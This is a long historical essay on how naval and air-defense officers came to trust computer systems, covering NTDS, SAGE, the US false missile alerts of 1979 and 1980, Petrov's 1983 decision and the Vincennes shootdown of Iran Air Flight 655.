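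Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh of the NTDS project thought much of the equipment redundant. In May 1960 he told the board that decided what went into new ships that two consoles, a control panel and a signal converter could replace five consoles, six refrigerator-sized cabinets and an older converter. This would remove 7,000 pounds from high in the ship and reduce the crew by two. The board agreed, provided that the new program fit into the existing computers.

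According to Boslaugh's chapter on ETHW, the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, the computer took over calculating whether a missile could reach a chosen target, and when and where the two would meet. It also followed the steps of an engagement, checked the missile system for unsafe conditions and assessed whether the shot had worked. The engagement controller now sat at one of the system's own consoles and used the panel beside it to choose the type of missile, load the launcher and fire.

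The assurance to the captains was therefore literally true, because a person still operated the key after it moved to different equipment. Boslaugh describes no way for the program to fire by itself. But the controller now depended on one set of computers to track the target, predict the hit, check that firing was safe and judge the result. The older equipment used the same radars, so it had never been a fully independent check, but its operators had tracked the target themselves. Boslaugh does not record whether anyone explained this change to the captains.

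The angriest resistance came from the Bureau of Naval Weapons, which had always been responsible for this equipment. According to a story that Boslaugh calls a legend, a veteran engineer there retired after hearing where the firing key would go. Some of the bureau's officers demanded a letter from Lieutenant Commander Joseph Randolph, who was in charge of the change, promising to resign his commission if it failed, and he sent it.

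Some of this was a quarrel over areas of responsibility, but the technical doubt was sound, because the frigates' computers were already full and the programmers had a long list of other features to add. Captain Robert Foreman, who was to command *Wainwright*, the first ship with the new arrangement, had directed fighters in the Second World War and later run the project for the Terrier missile. He solved the problem by reading the program's documentation, ranking every function by importance and asking the programmers to cut the least important ones until the new part fitted.

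Foreman's future combat information center officer and chief technician spent months at a shore site looking for errors in the program. When the programmers installed the finished version in September 1965, they had it running without errors in three days. In the summer of 1966, *Wainwright* shot down six targets on a missile range. Boslaugh doesn't say how many missiles this took.

### Could a digital computer aim a missile?

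Many naval weapons engineers doubted digital computers for a different reason. A fire-control computer works out where to point a radar and a launcher so that a missile will meet its target. The existing ones were analog. They represented quantities such as range and speed with voltages and turning shafts, which all changed together as the target moved. A digital computer carries out one instruction after another, and the engineers did not see how it could switch between so many calculations fast enough to keep up.

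According to Boslaugh, they had no idea how fast the instructions ran. The tactical computers on the trial ships executed about 100,000 instructions a second. If one round of the calculation took 1,000 instructions, the computer would finish 100 rounds a second, and an aircraft flying at 600 knots would move about ten feet between answers.

The analog computers for Talos, the Navy's long-range anti-aircraft missile, kept breaking down. In early 1962 the Talos manager, impressed by how reliable the Naval Tactical Data System's computers were, asked the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to try a digital computer. Andrew Sheetz, an engineer who knew almost nothing about computers, took on the job. He first diagrammed everything the analog machine did in parallel and concluded that copying it piece by piece would waste the digital computer's capacity. He instead devised new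 calculations to turn the incoming measurements into the required pointing orders.

By early 1963 Sheetz had a commercial computer running with simulated parts of the missile system. A year later he had a military one, the Univac 1218, working with a real Talos radar and a simulated launcher. The team then took it to sea in the cruiser *Albany* and fired live missiles.

The engineers were wrong in principle, but the 1218 could only just do the job, so the Navy moved to a model with twice the speed and memory. Late in 1966 it began replacing the analog computers in four of its Talos cruisers, *Long Beach*, *Albany*, *Chicago* and *Columbus*. The managers of Tartar, a shorter-range missile, needed a different argument because their analog computers did not break down often enough to justify the cost of replacing them. They won approval by showing that a change to the missile system would take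 a few months if it only required a new program, but two years or more if it required new machinery.

### The radar station off North Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the Navy used the system for a job that hand plotting could not do. American carriers in the Gulf of Tonkin launched air raids on North Vietnam from about 150 miles offshore, within reach of North Vietnamese aircraft. To protect them, the Navy stationed a ship about 30 miles off the coast to track all aircraft in the area. The services sent this ship their flight plans 12 to 18 hours ahead, and pilots checked in when they entered the zone and checked out when they left. If the crew could account for every friendly aircraft, any other aircraft was presumably hostile. Even then, the ship normally sent a fighter to investigate, and the crew fired a missile only at a clear and immediate threat.

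Boslaugh's *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat* puts the zone at about 50,000 square miles, with an average of around 100 aircraft in it and sometimes more than 300. The first cruisers to try the job plotted by hand and were overwhelmed. *Chicago*, newly fitted with the Naval Tactical Data System, took over on June 15, 1966, and succeeded. After that, the Navy sent only ships equipped with the system.

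The operators still limited how many aircraft the system could track. As in the original design, they marked each aircraft on a radar screen, and each operator could keep about five tracks accurate at once. A frigate with six operators could therefore follow about 30 aircraft. At the busiest times as many as five ships and a radar aircraft shared the work over the radio link, which might bring the total to 200. The operators had little time left to look for the most important aircraft, hostile ones and friendly ones in distress.

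In the summer of 1966 some of the captains on this duty asked their superiors for a device that would enter friendly aircraft into the computer automatically. The device passed replies from friendly aircraft's transponders straight to the computer, so that operators could concentrate on everything else. Hughes Aircraft installed a test model in the frigate *Belknap* in 1967. That December her captain reported that the device had gone from promising to "absolutely essential" for the work.

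The other large task was guiding fighters. Chief Larry Nowell, an enlisted controller, directed more than 1,500 intercepts from *Mahan* and *Chicago*, more than 100 of them in combat. The pilots he guided shot down 13 aircraft. Most of the other intercepts were routine jobs, such as leading a pilot short of fuel to a tanker.

### *Sterett*, April 19, 1972

Ships on the station rarely fired their own missiles because North Vietnamese pilots stayed out of range. Two of the exceptions involved *Sterett* and *Biddle*, later sister ships of *Wainwright* built with the firing key at the system's consoles.

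*Sterett* had already directed an Air Force fighter that shot down a MiG-21 on February 21, 1972. The ship's *Command History* also credits her with two more on March 30. On April 19 she was protecting three other warships while they shelled the coast near Dong Hoi. According to *The Battle of Dong Hoi*, an account on a website about the ship, her tactical officer, Lieutenant Commander Steve Abrams, had asked in advance for permission to fire missiles if any MiGs appeared. The officer coordinating the force's air defense had agreed, so the ship did not have to ask again when the attack came.

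A MiG came out of the coastal mountains and bombed the destroyer *Higbee*, wrecking a gun mount and wounding four sailors. *Sterett* fired two missiles at it, and the second hit. Elden Miller, one of *Sterett*'s computer technicians, told Boslaugh that the target was closer than the missile's normal minimum range, so the missile flew straight without homing. He credited the hit to the accurate data that the Naval Tactical Data System had passed to the fire-control computers. *Sterett* fired two more missiles at a second MiG, and the missiles and the plane vanished from the radar together. The crew counted this as another kill, but Vietnam War Commemoration's *Battle of Dong Hoi* lists only one MiG kill, along with two boats.

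As the ships withdrew, the system picked up two small boats approaching at high speed, and *Sterett* aimed a missile radar at one of them. The radar then switched automatically from the boat to an object in the air, because the fire-control system had a rule that anything rising from a surface target was a missile. Seconds later, operators in another compartment detected what they identified as the homing radar of a Soviet-built Styx anti-ship missile. The crew fired two Terriers, which exploded inside a cloud, and the object disappeared.

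*Sterett*'s crew believed that they had made history by shooting down a missile with a missile, but analysts later doubted it. Stuart Slade notes on NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons, that by Russian accounts the Soviet Union did not supply North Vietnam with such missiles until 1974. The engineers' rule was sensible, and a person still gave the order to fire. But the crew had also relied on the rule to identify the target, and they probably misidentified it. They were still right to shoot, because a missile might have been seconds away.

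### *Biddle*, July 19, 1972

*Biddle* was on the radar station on a moonless night. Two fighters normally circled nearby to protect her, but one had left to escort a damaged bomber back to its carrier. Lieutenant Ralph Muse, who was in charge of the combat information center, asked for two more. The fleet's watch officer refused because the regular replacements were due within the hour.

The warning came from a team aboard *Biddle* that listened to North Vietnamese radio, not from the computer. When Muse asked whether they had heard anything unusual, they told him to look south of Hanoi. The officer at the weapons console found two aircraft there, heading for the ship over the water, and had missile radars on the leader within seconds. When the MiGs were less than nine miles away, an alarm showed that their radar was on the ship. Muse called for the captain but ordered two missiles fired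 without waiting for him or for permission from the fleet. He then had the launcher reloaded, which took less than 30 seconds. By then Captain Edward Carter had arrived. The leading MiG disappeared from the radar, and the other turned for home.

About 15 minutes later, three more came in just above the sea at 500 knots, only seven miles and about 50 seconds from the ship. They flew so low that the missile radars struggled to track them, and Carter had the guns fire a barrage across their path. *Biddle* fired two more missiles and more than 80 shells. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 074*, the Navy's own account, also counts five attackers in two waves. It credits the ship with shooting down one MiG with missiles and probably another with guns, but notes that accounts conflict.

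The Naval Tactical Data System gave Muse a current picture and let his crew aim within seconds. It did not identify the aircraft, and the barrage did not depend on its precision. The officers of 1962 had feared that a computer would take command away from them. On *Biddle*, the attack came too fast for the captain to make the decision, and Muse, a lieutenant, made it rather than the computer.

### Why the fleet came round

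The system got into the ships because of orders from above. Admiral Burke protected the project, and the Navy bought equipment before it had test results. Captains also had little choice about switching the system on. In Graf's judgment, the naval staff's briefings to the fleet may have saved it. Senior officers did not always understand what they approved. Boslaugh recalls on ETHW that he asked a board of admirals to let the project rewire missile switchboards in nine frigates. After five minutes the chairman stopped him, said that nobody had understood a word, and approved the change because the missile office supported it and the two presenters "look honest".

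Captains were not allowed to refuse the system, so their use of it is weak evidence that they trusted it. However, nobody ordered them to ask later for a device that gave the computer more of the work. The requests from the radar station in 1966 are therefore the best evidence that attitudes had changed.

Boslaugh writes that Vietnam "seemed to sell" the fleet on the system, which fits the requests, but by his own dates acceptance began before combat. In *Legacy of NTDS* he describes fleet officers as comfortable with the system by late 1965, months before *Chicago* took over the radar station. In October 1964 Rear Admiral Bernard Strean, who had just led three nuclear-powered ships around the world, called the system the greatest advance in directing a battle since radar. He praised the equipment's reliability and said that the time lost to breakdowns over several years came to minutes,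 not hours or days.

Crews could see that the system was reliable, and sailors could repair it, which better explains the change in officers' attitudes before Vietnam. The program corrections made in 1962 probably mattered just as much, because anyone would still have lost patience with programs that stopped every few hours.

A new generation of officers may have helped, but the evidence is thin. Tours lasted two or three years, so most of the captains who complained in 1962 had probably left their ships by 1965. Neither Graf nor Boslaugh tracked whether individual officers changed their minds. Age alone does not explain much, since Foreman and Strean were not newcomers.

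The system also did not weaken command in the way its critics had expected. Wayne Meyer, who later ran the project for Aegis, the system's successor, noted in 1977 that admirals who could see the same picture as their ships asked fewer questions and interfered less.

But officers mainly accepted the system's better picture of the sky and its faster control of fighters and missiles. When the computers ran short of memory in the mid-1960s, the project let crews unload functions they were not using. Boslaugh gives threat evaluation and weapons assignment, the function that had made the visiting officers uneasy, as an example of one a ship could do without in peacetime. In his accounts of *Sterett* and *Biddle*, he does not describe any officer taking or rejecting that function's advice.

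## Computers that warned of attack, from SAGE to the Soviet alarm of 1983

The Air Force put a computer between its officers and its fighters a few years before the Navy did. After the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, Washington decided to spend more on air defense. By the end of 1950 it had authorized a chain of 75 radar stations, according to *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, an official history by the Air Defense Command. The stations' reports still had to be combined, and the narrator of an Air Force film warned that a mass raid of fast bombers could arrive before crews had worked out its tracks (transcript, Computer History Museum, 2017), a problem the Navy also had with jets. The Air Force's solution was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

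### Steering fighters from the ground

*The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) describes a final design for SAGE of 24 direction centers, each with two enormous computers that combined signals from hundreds of radars. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each center. Most sat at consoles, where they saw a filtered picture of the sky and gave the computer instructions.

SAGE could steer a fighter through its autopilot, a far more direct form of control than any frigate captain accepted from the Naval Tactical Data System. In an account at the Computer History Museum (2022), a former controller describes practice flights in which two or three interceptors took turns attacking a training jet. The controller entered instructions at the console, and the pilots slaved their autopilots to them, so the aircraft turned as the controller wished. A person on the ground still decided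 where each fighter went.

The controller was proud of the work and called it a high-tech operation for its time. The account describes what the pilots did but not whether they liked it. Another controller, on the veterans' website *Stories about SAGE*, found guiding fighters fun, like being paid to play video games, but came to despise the exercises. The unit scored a "kill" rate of about 99 percent, commanders praised everyone, and the controller went away angry that it had all been "a sham". That controller left the Air Force in 1979. The account shows some distrust of the scores and the commanders who believed them, but hardly any of it concerned the computer's tracking.

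Rozee quotes George Valley, a physicist who had helped to start the project, as saying that anyone who thought SAGE won acceptance on excellence alone was "a potential customer for the Brooklyn Bridge". The Air Force as an institution showed little doubt about SAGE. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen command and control systems that the Air Force began developing in the late 1950s, most of them descended in some way from SAGE.

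### Two kinds of sensor

SAGE's fighters could not stop a ballistic missile. Computers could only warn of one, and officers had to decide whether to believe the warning. In an early case in 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers soon realized that the report was false, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers on false warnings.

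By the late 1970s, warnings went to four command posts. The main one was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command. The others were the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup center in Maryland.

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of an official inquiry, call the main safeguard "dual phenomenology". Officers looked for every launch with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and some minutes later ground radars should detect the missile itself. Natural heat sources can fool a satellite, and debris falling from orbit can fool a radar, but very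 few things other than a missile will trigger both, one after the other, in the right places and at the right times. Since the procedure is to check the other sensor, a duty officer doesn't need a hunch or special courage to question a warning.

For this to work, the data also has to travel by separate routes. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four command posts. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which analyzed it and passed on the result. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack against the sensor data. For land-based missiles, the officer could look for launches on the satellite display but had to rely on NORAD's analysis of most of the radar data.

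When something looked odd, the four posts held a conference call at one of three levels. Duty officers handled the lowest, the missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, and nobody had ever called one. Officers dismissed warnings routinely. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America.

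Early on October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast detected what looked like a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the resulting call and described it the same day in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). He listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Strictly speaking, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started an emergency call to Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officer held off because no other radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater explain that the radar had detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

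The officer was right, but the check was weak because a second radar is the same kind of sensor as the first and might have detected the same rocket body.

### Exercise data on live screens, November 9, 1979

Five weeks later the warning screens at NORAD showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. It was a test scenario that had got into the live system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter a detailed account, which Odom forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). It allows a rough timeline:

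- **At the start:** the computers sent the warning automatically to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.
- **Within one minute:** officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed things that could not be there in a real attack, and the staff at NORAD began to notice them too. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were working normally and showed no submarine missiles.
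- **Within six minutes:** a threat assessment conference, called by the Pentagon's duty officer, judged the attack false.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident that no attack was under way. Brown may have counted only up to an earlier judgment.

Brown wrote that the NORAD staff could not immediately identify the display as false, which is to be expected, since test scenarios are meant to look like attacks. Studying the screen more closely would have done little good. Data that had not passed through the same computer exposed the error.

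By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, but admitted that mistakes had been made and promised to review the procedures for launching the fighters and the command post. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

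The best-known story about this alarm may instead describe the alarm of June 3, 1980. In his memoirs Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, retold what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 9, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that date. But three calls would be hard to fit into Brown's six minutes, and the June alarm, which began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, better matches the time in the story.

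Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, however, NORAD's commander wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both (Hartinger 1980). The Air Force then built a separate test center so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system again. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the center's cost at $16 million.

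### A string of twos, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared them began changing some of the zeros to twos at random.

On May 28 the screens at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup center's showed 9,000. Nobody acted, though NORAD began to investigate. The next failure lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, reconstructed it from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using mainly NORAD's own times:

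| June 3, Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends all alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD says that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 2:29 | SAC's screen clears, and crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
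| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

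Air Force personnel interviewed by Hart and Goldwater's staff said they had decided within minutes that the data was wrong because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers jumped about in a way no real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. According to Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (1980), the display at one point indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

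NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed the attack, and its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. When SAC rang to ask about the missiles, NORAD could truthfully say that its screen showed none.

The false alarm recurred three days later. NORAD had returned to the June 3 setup to try to reproduce the fault, and a program it had added to catch the fault failed. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup center's showed 2,020. Podvig points out that random twos do not explain the 6, or the 9,000 in May. NORAD denied the attack within four minutes and the conference ended, but SAC had already sent its crews to start their engines, and its alert lasted 17 minutes.

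Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people correctly judged the equipment's information to be false. They thought starting the engines was prudent. GAO was harsher in 1985, when it told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Podvig takes the June alarms as a warning against relying too much on a human in the loop, which American policy on nuclear weapons now requires. He cannot find a good reason for either conference called on June 3, since the officers could already see that the sensors showed nothing. They had a checklist for responding to an attack but none for reporting that they didn't trust the screen and didn't know what was wrong with it.

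His criticism is fair but incomplete. On June 3, officers took a few minutes to disbelieve the display and about half an hour to call everything off. In between, an aircraft took off because of a conference that, by Hart and Goldwater's account, the duty officer had called to end the matter. But none of this was a step toward launching a missile. The officers doubted the machine quickly enough, but their procedures gave them few ways to act on the doubt.

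After the false alerts of 1980, NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped testing the lines with messages in the attack format. The command posts kept special voice lines open between them at all times. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commands not to move forces on a computer-generated warning unless data straight from the sensors confirmed it. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a staff report dated June 14, describes a conference call held to make sure that every command understood the new procedures. The government released the report in January 2025 with the procedures blacked out.

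### Petrov's decision, September 26, 1983

No official inquiry into the Soviet alarm of 1983 is public. The account of what Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov saw and thought that night comes mainly from interviews he gave after the Cold War, so there is no timeline as precise as NORAD's. There is no obvious reason to disbelieve him, but he was explaining a famous decision years later.

Shortly after midnight, Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Relations with the United States were bad, and American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. An alarm sounded, and the satellite system showed one American missile, then more, up to five. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) retells this from a 1999 *Washington Post* report and adds that Petrov's job was to alert his superiors.

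Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, had only minutes to judge the alarm, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and everyone above him in the chain of command needed part of that time. He reported that the alarm was false. The accepted explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system. Physics Today adds that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

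The radars could see a missile only after it had climbed above their horizon, some minutes after the satellite would detect the launch. An empty radar screen was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm at first, and became stronger with every minute that passed. The Soviet Union had two kinds of sensor, as the United States did, but the rule of checking one against the other could not help Petrov when he needed it.

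The argument about five missiles was better, but it depended on a guess about American plans. A large attack made sense if the United States aimed to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. But Soviet leaders in those years also feared a small strike meant to kill them and cut their communications, and an officer who was most worried about that might have taken the same five missiles for a real attack.

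Petrov, a colonel in a rigid hierarchy, told his superiors that a prized new system was wrong before he could prove it. His report mattered, but he could not launch anything and his superiors had checks of their own, so Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) overstates his part when it repeats the usual description of him as the man who saved the world.

### Why one alarm proves little

Petrov and the American duty officers were right every time, and a calculation with invented figures suggests that this was mostly not luck. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and that the warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives two false alarms a year. Only about 1 alarm in 550 would then be real, so an officer who judged every alarm to be false would almost always be right.

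In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there will on average be one attack, and the system will detect 0.99 of it, so to speak. In the same period there will be about 548 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 548) ≈ 0.0018,

or about 1 in 550. Because attacks are so rare, an officer who disbelieves the alarm will be right 549 times out of 550.

Suppose a second sensor of a different kind also detects 99 percent of attacks, and wrongly confirms only one in a thousand of the first sensor's false alarms. If the first sensor gives an alarm and the second shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 55,000. If the second sensor agrees, the chance rises to 64 percent, which still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that nobody has fired anything. Agreement between the two sensors is therefore a reason to wake the president but a poor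 basis for launching.

The one-in-a-thousand figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a test scenario simulates both satellite and radar data and is fed into a computer that handles both, the two will agree perfectly. In 1979 the officers avoided this problem because some sensors had their own lines.

The chance of attack before any alarm matters even more, and nobody knows it. In a crisis, it might be 1 in 1,000 a day. With everything else unchanged, a single alarm would then be real about 15 percent of the time. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when few people expected war. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same faults during a serious confrontation might have made officials jumpy enough to launch bombers, or do worse.

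### The cost of waiting

An officer who always disbelieves single alarms will also disbelieve the one that is real. In June 1980 Brown wrote to Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts after the officers had decided that the June 3 data was false, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy might even create such data deliberately before attacking.

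Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack takes time that commanders may not have. Radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites did. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive much sooner and destroy many of the sensors and command posts, so the whole system might keep working only very briefly. On October 3, 1979, Odom could have connected Brzezinski and the president at once, but he wrote that their data would have been too uncertain for anyone to decide anything with confidence.

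The American solution was to protect the force without first having to believe the alarm. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, another memo to Carter, explained that in the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 they waited on the ground, which was possible only because crews would run to their aircraft at any warning, however unlikely. Because starting engines is easy to undo, SAC's controllers could order it on very weak evidence, while anything irreversible needed much stronger evidence. This also explains the second alert on June 6, which Podvig found so hard to justify, since the crews' response did not depend on anyone's opinion about whether the attack was real.

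Even a minor precaution carries a risk if the other side is watching. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and raise their own alert level in response, starting a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

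## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

The duty officers who dismissed false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 were not under fire and could check one kind of sensor against another. Captain Will Rogers of the US cruiser *Vincennes* was in a worse position. On July 3, 1988, his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Iran and flew toward the ship. Rogers took it for a fighter and fired two missiles about four minutes after he first heard of it. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its regular run to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

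*Vincennes* carried Aegis, then the Navy's newest air-defense system. Aegis recordings show that the aircraft was climbing and sending a code of the kind airliners use, but the crew reported a descending F-14. The recordings only partly support the view that the crew did not believe a system that was right.

### From radar track to missile

Aegis joins a radar, computers and missiles into one system, and in 1988 its screens still used the symbols of the Naval Tactical Data System. The best public description of the version aboard *Vincennes* is in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. An aircraft went through the system roughly like this:

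1. The radar detected the aircraft. The computers gave it a track number and worked out its position, height, course and speed.
2. The ship sent a radio question to the aircraft's transponder, which answered with a code. The Navy calls this identification friend or foe, or IFF.
3. An operator, or a preset rule, labeled the track.
4. The track appeared as a symbol on four large screens in front of the captain. An operator who selected it at a console could also read its figures on a small text display.
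5. If the captain meant to fire, operators assigned a missile and a fire-control radar to the track, and the captain turned a key.
6. The missile flew toward the target and, in its last seconds, homed on the energy that the fire-control radar bounced off it.

The large screens could not show altitude, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to read its altitude on a console, wait, and read it again.

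### How much the captain leaves to the computer

Kahn and colleagues write that an Aegis crew can do all identification by hand or leave parts of it to three preset rules that it can switch on separately. One rule sends IFF queries to aircraft in a chosen area, another labels tracks by position, speed, course and IFF reply, and the third removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather, from the display. Two more rules govern firing. "Auto SM" (for Standard Missile) puts Aegis in semi-automatic mode, and "Auto-Special" puts it in automatic mode, in which the crew can still halt an engagement.

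The rules *Vincennes* was using on July 3 were modest. Under one, the system queried every track more than five miles away once a minute. Another labeled unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies only if they were very high and flying faster than 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed. Others were supposed to alert operators to inbound aircraft at certain distances, but none of these alerts went off, and Fogarty's findings do not explain why. None of the rules listed in the released report could fire a missile. The only weapon set to automatic was a short-range gun, which the crew had on "hold fire".

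A captain who wants to prevent a launch can leave Auto-Special off. Newer ships also have a Fire Inhibit Switch, and turning its key to "off" disables the launchers, whatever the computer recommends (Montgomery 2019, *Trust in the Machine*, citing Paul Scharre's *Army of None*).

### Seven minutes

The crew had reason to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the US frigate *Stark* the year before. In late June Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. That morning Iranian boats fired at the ship's helicopter. *Vincennes* and another American warship opened fire on the boats at 10:13 Iranian time. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

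Fogarty's team matched the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Iranian time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, code 6760 | Operators begin to follow the track |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
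| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,400 feet | Officers begin to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

Rogers could not wait much longer. His missiles were less likely to hit a target closer than ten miles, and an Iranian fighter with Maverick missiles could attack from as far as 13 miles. The airliner was covering more than six miles a minute. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center.

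The crew sent nine radio warnings and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

At first, senior officers believed the crew. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft had been outside its normal air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his account with Fogarty's findings, which contradict all three points.

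### A code from the wrong aircraft

Airliner transponders reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is a military mode, and Airbus said it had never delivered an aircraft equipped for it.

Aegis automatically sent identification queries to Flight 655 and recorded only one reply, 6760 in Mode III. The identification supervisor also had a separate device for querying aircraft manually. It picked up replies from one patch of sky, and the operator had to move that patch to follow an aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew perhaps six or seven miles in that time, but the patch stayed over the airfield. Radio signals travelled unusually far along the sea surface that day, so the device could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. It showed Mode II 1100, a code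 that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

So the mistaken identification began with an operator who believed a machine. The reading was probably genuine, but it came from the wrong aircraft.

After that the error was hard to correct. The operator who coordinated the air picture queried the aircraft's transponder again, got only the Mode III code, and went on treating the aircraft as an F-14. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen. One officer told Rogers that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

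### The descent that did not happen

The recordings show that Flight 655 did not descend before the missiles hit, but several of the ship's crew testified that it did. Others remembered it climbing or never saw its altitude fall. Crowe, who reviewed the investigation, called the reports of a descent the most puzzling mistake of all.

Someone may have confused distance with altitude. The coordinator remembered giving reports once a mile from 11 miles inward. The airliner was at 11,400 feet when it was 15 miles away, so a listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" might have mistaken miles for thousands of feet. General George Crist, the American commander for the region, wrote that the coordinator had reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate a listener would infer from that mistake. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have called out distances that others misunderstood, or might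 have misread the display himself.

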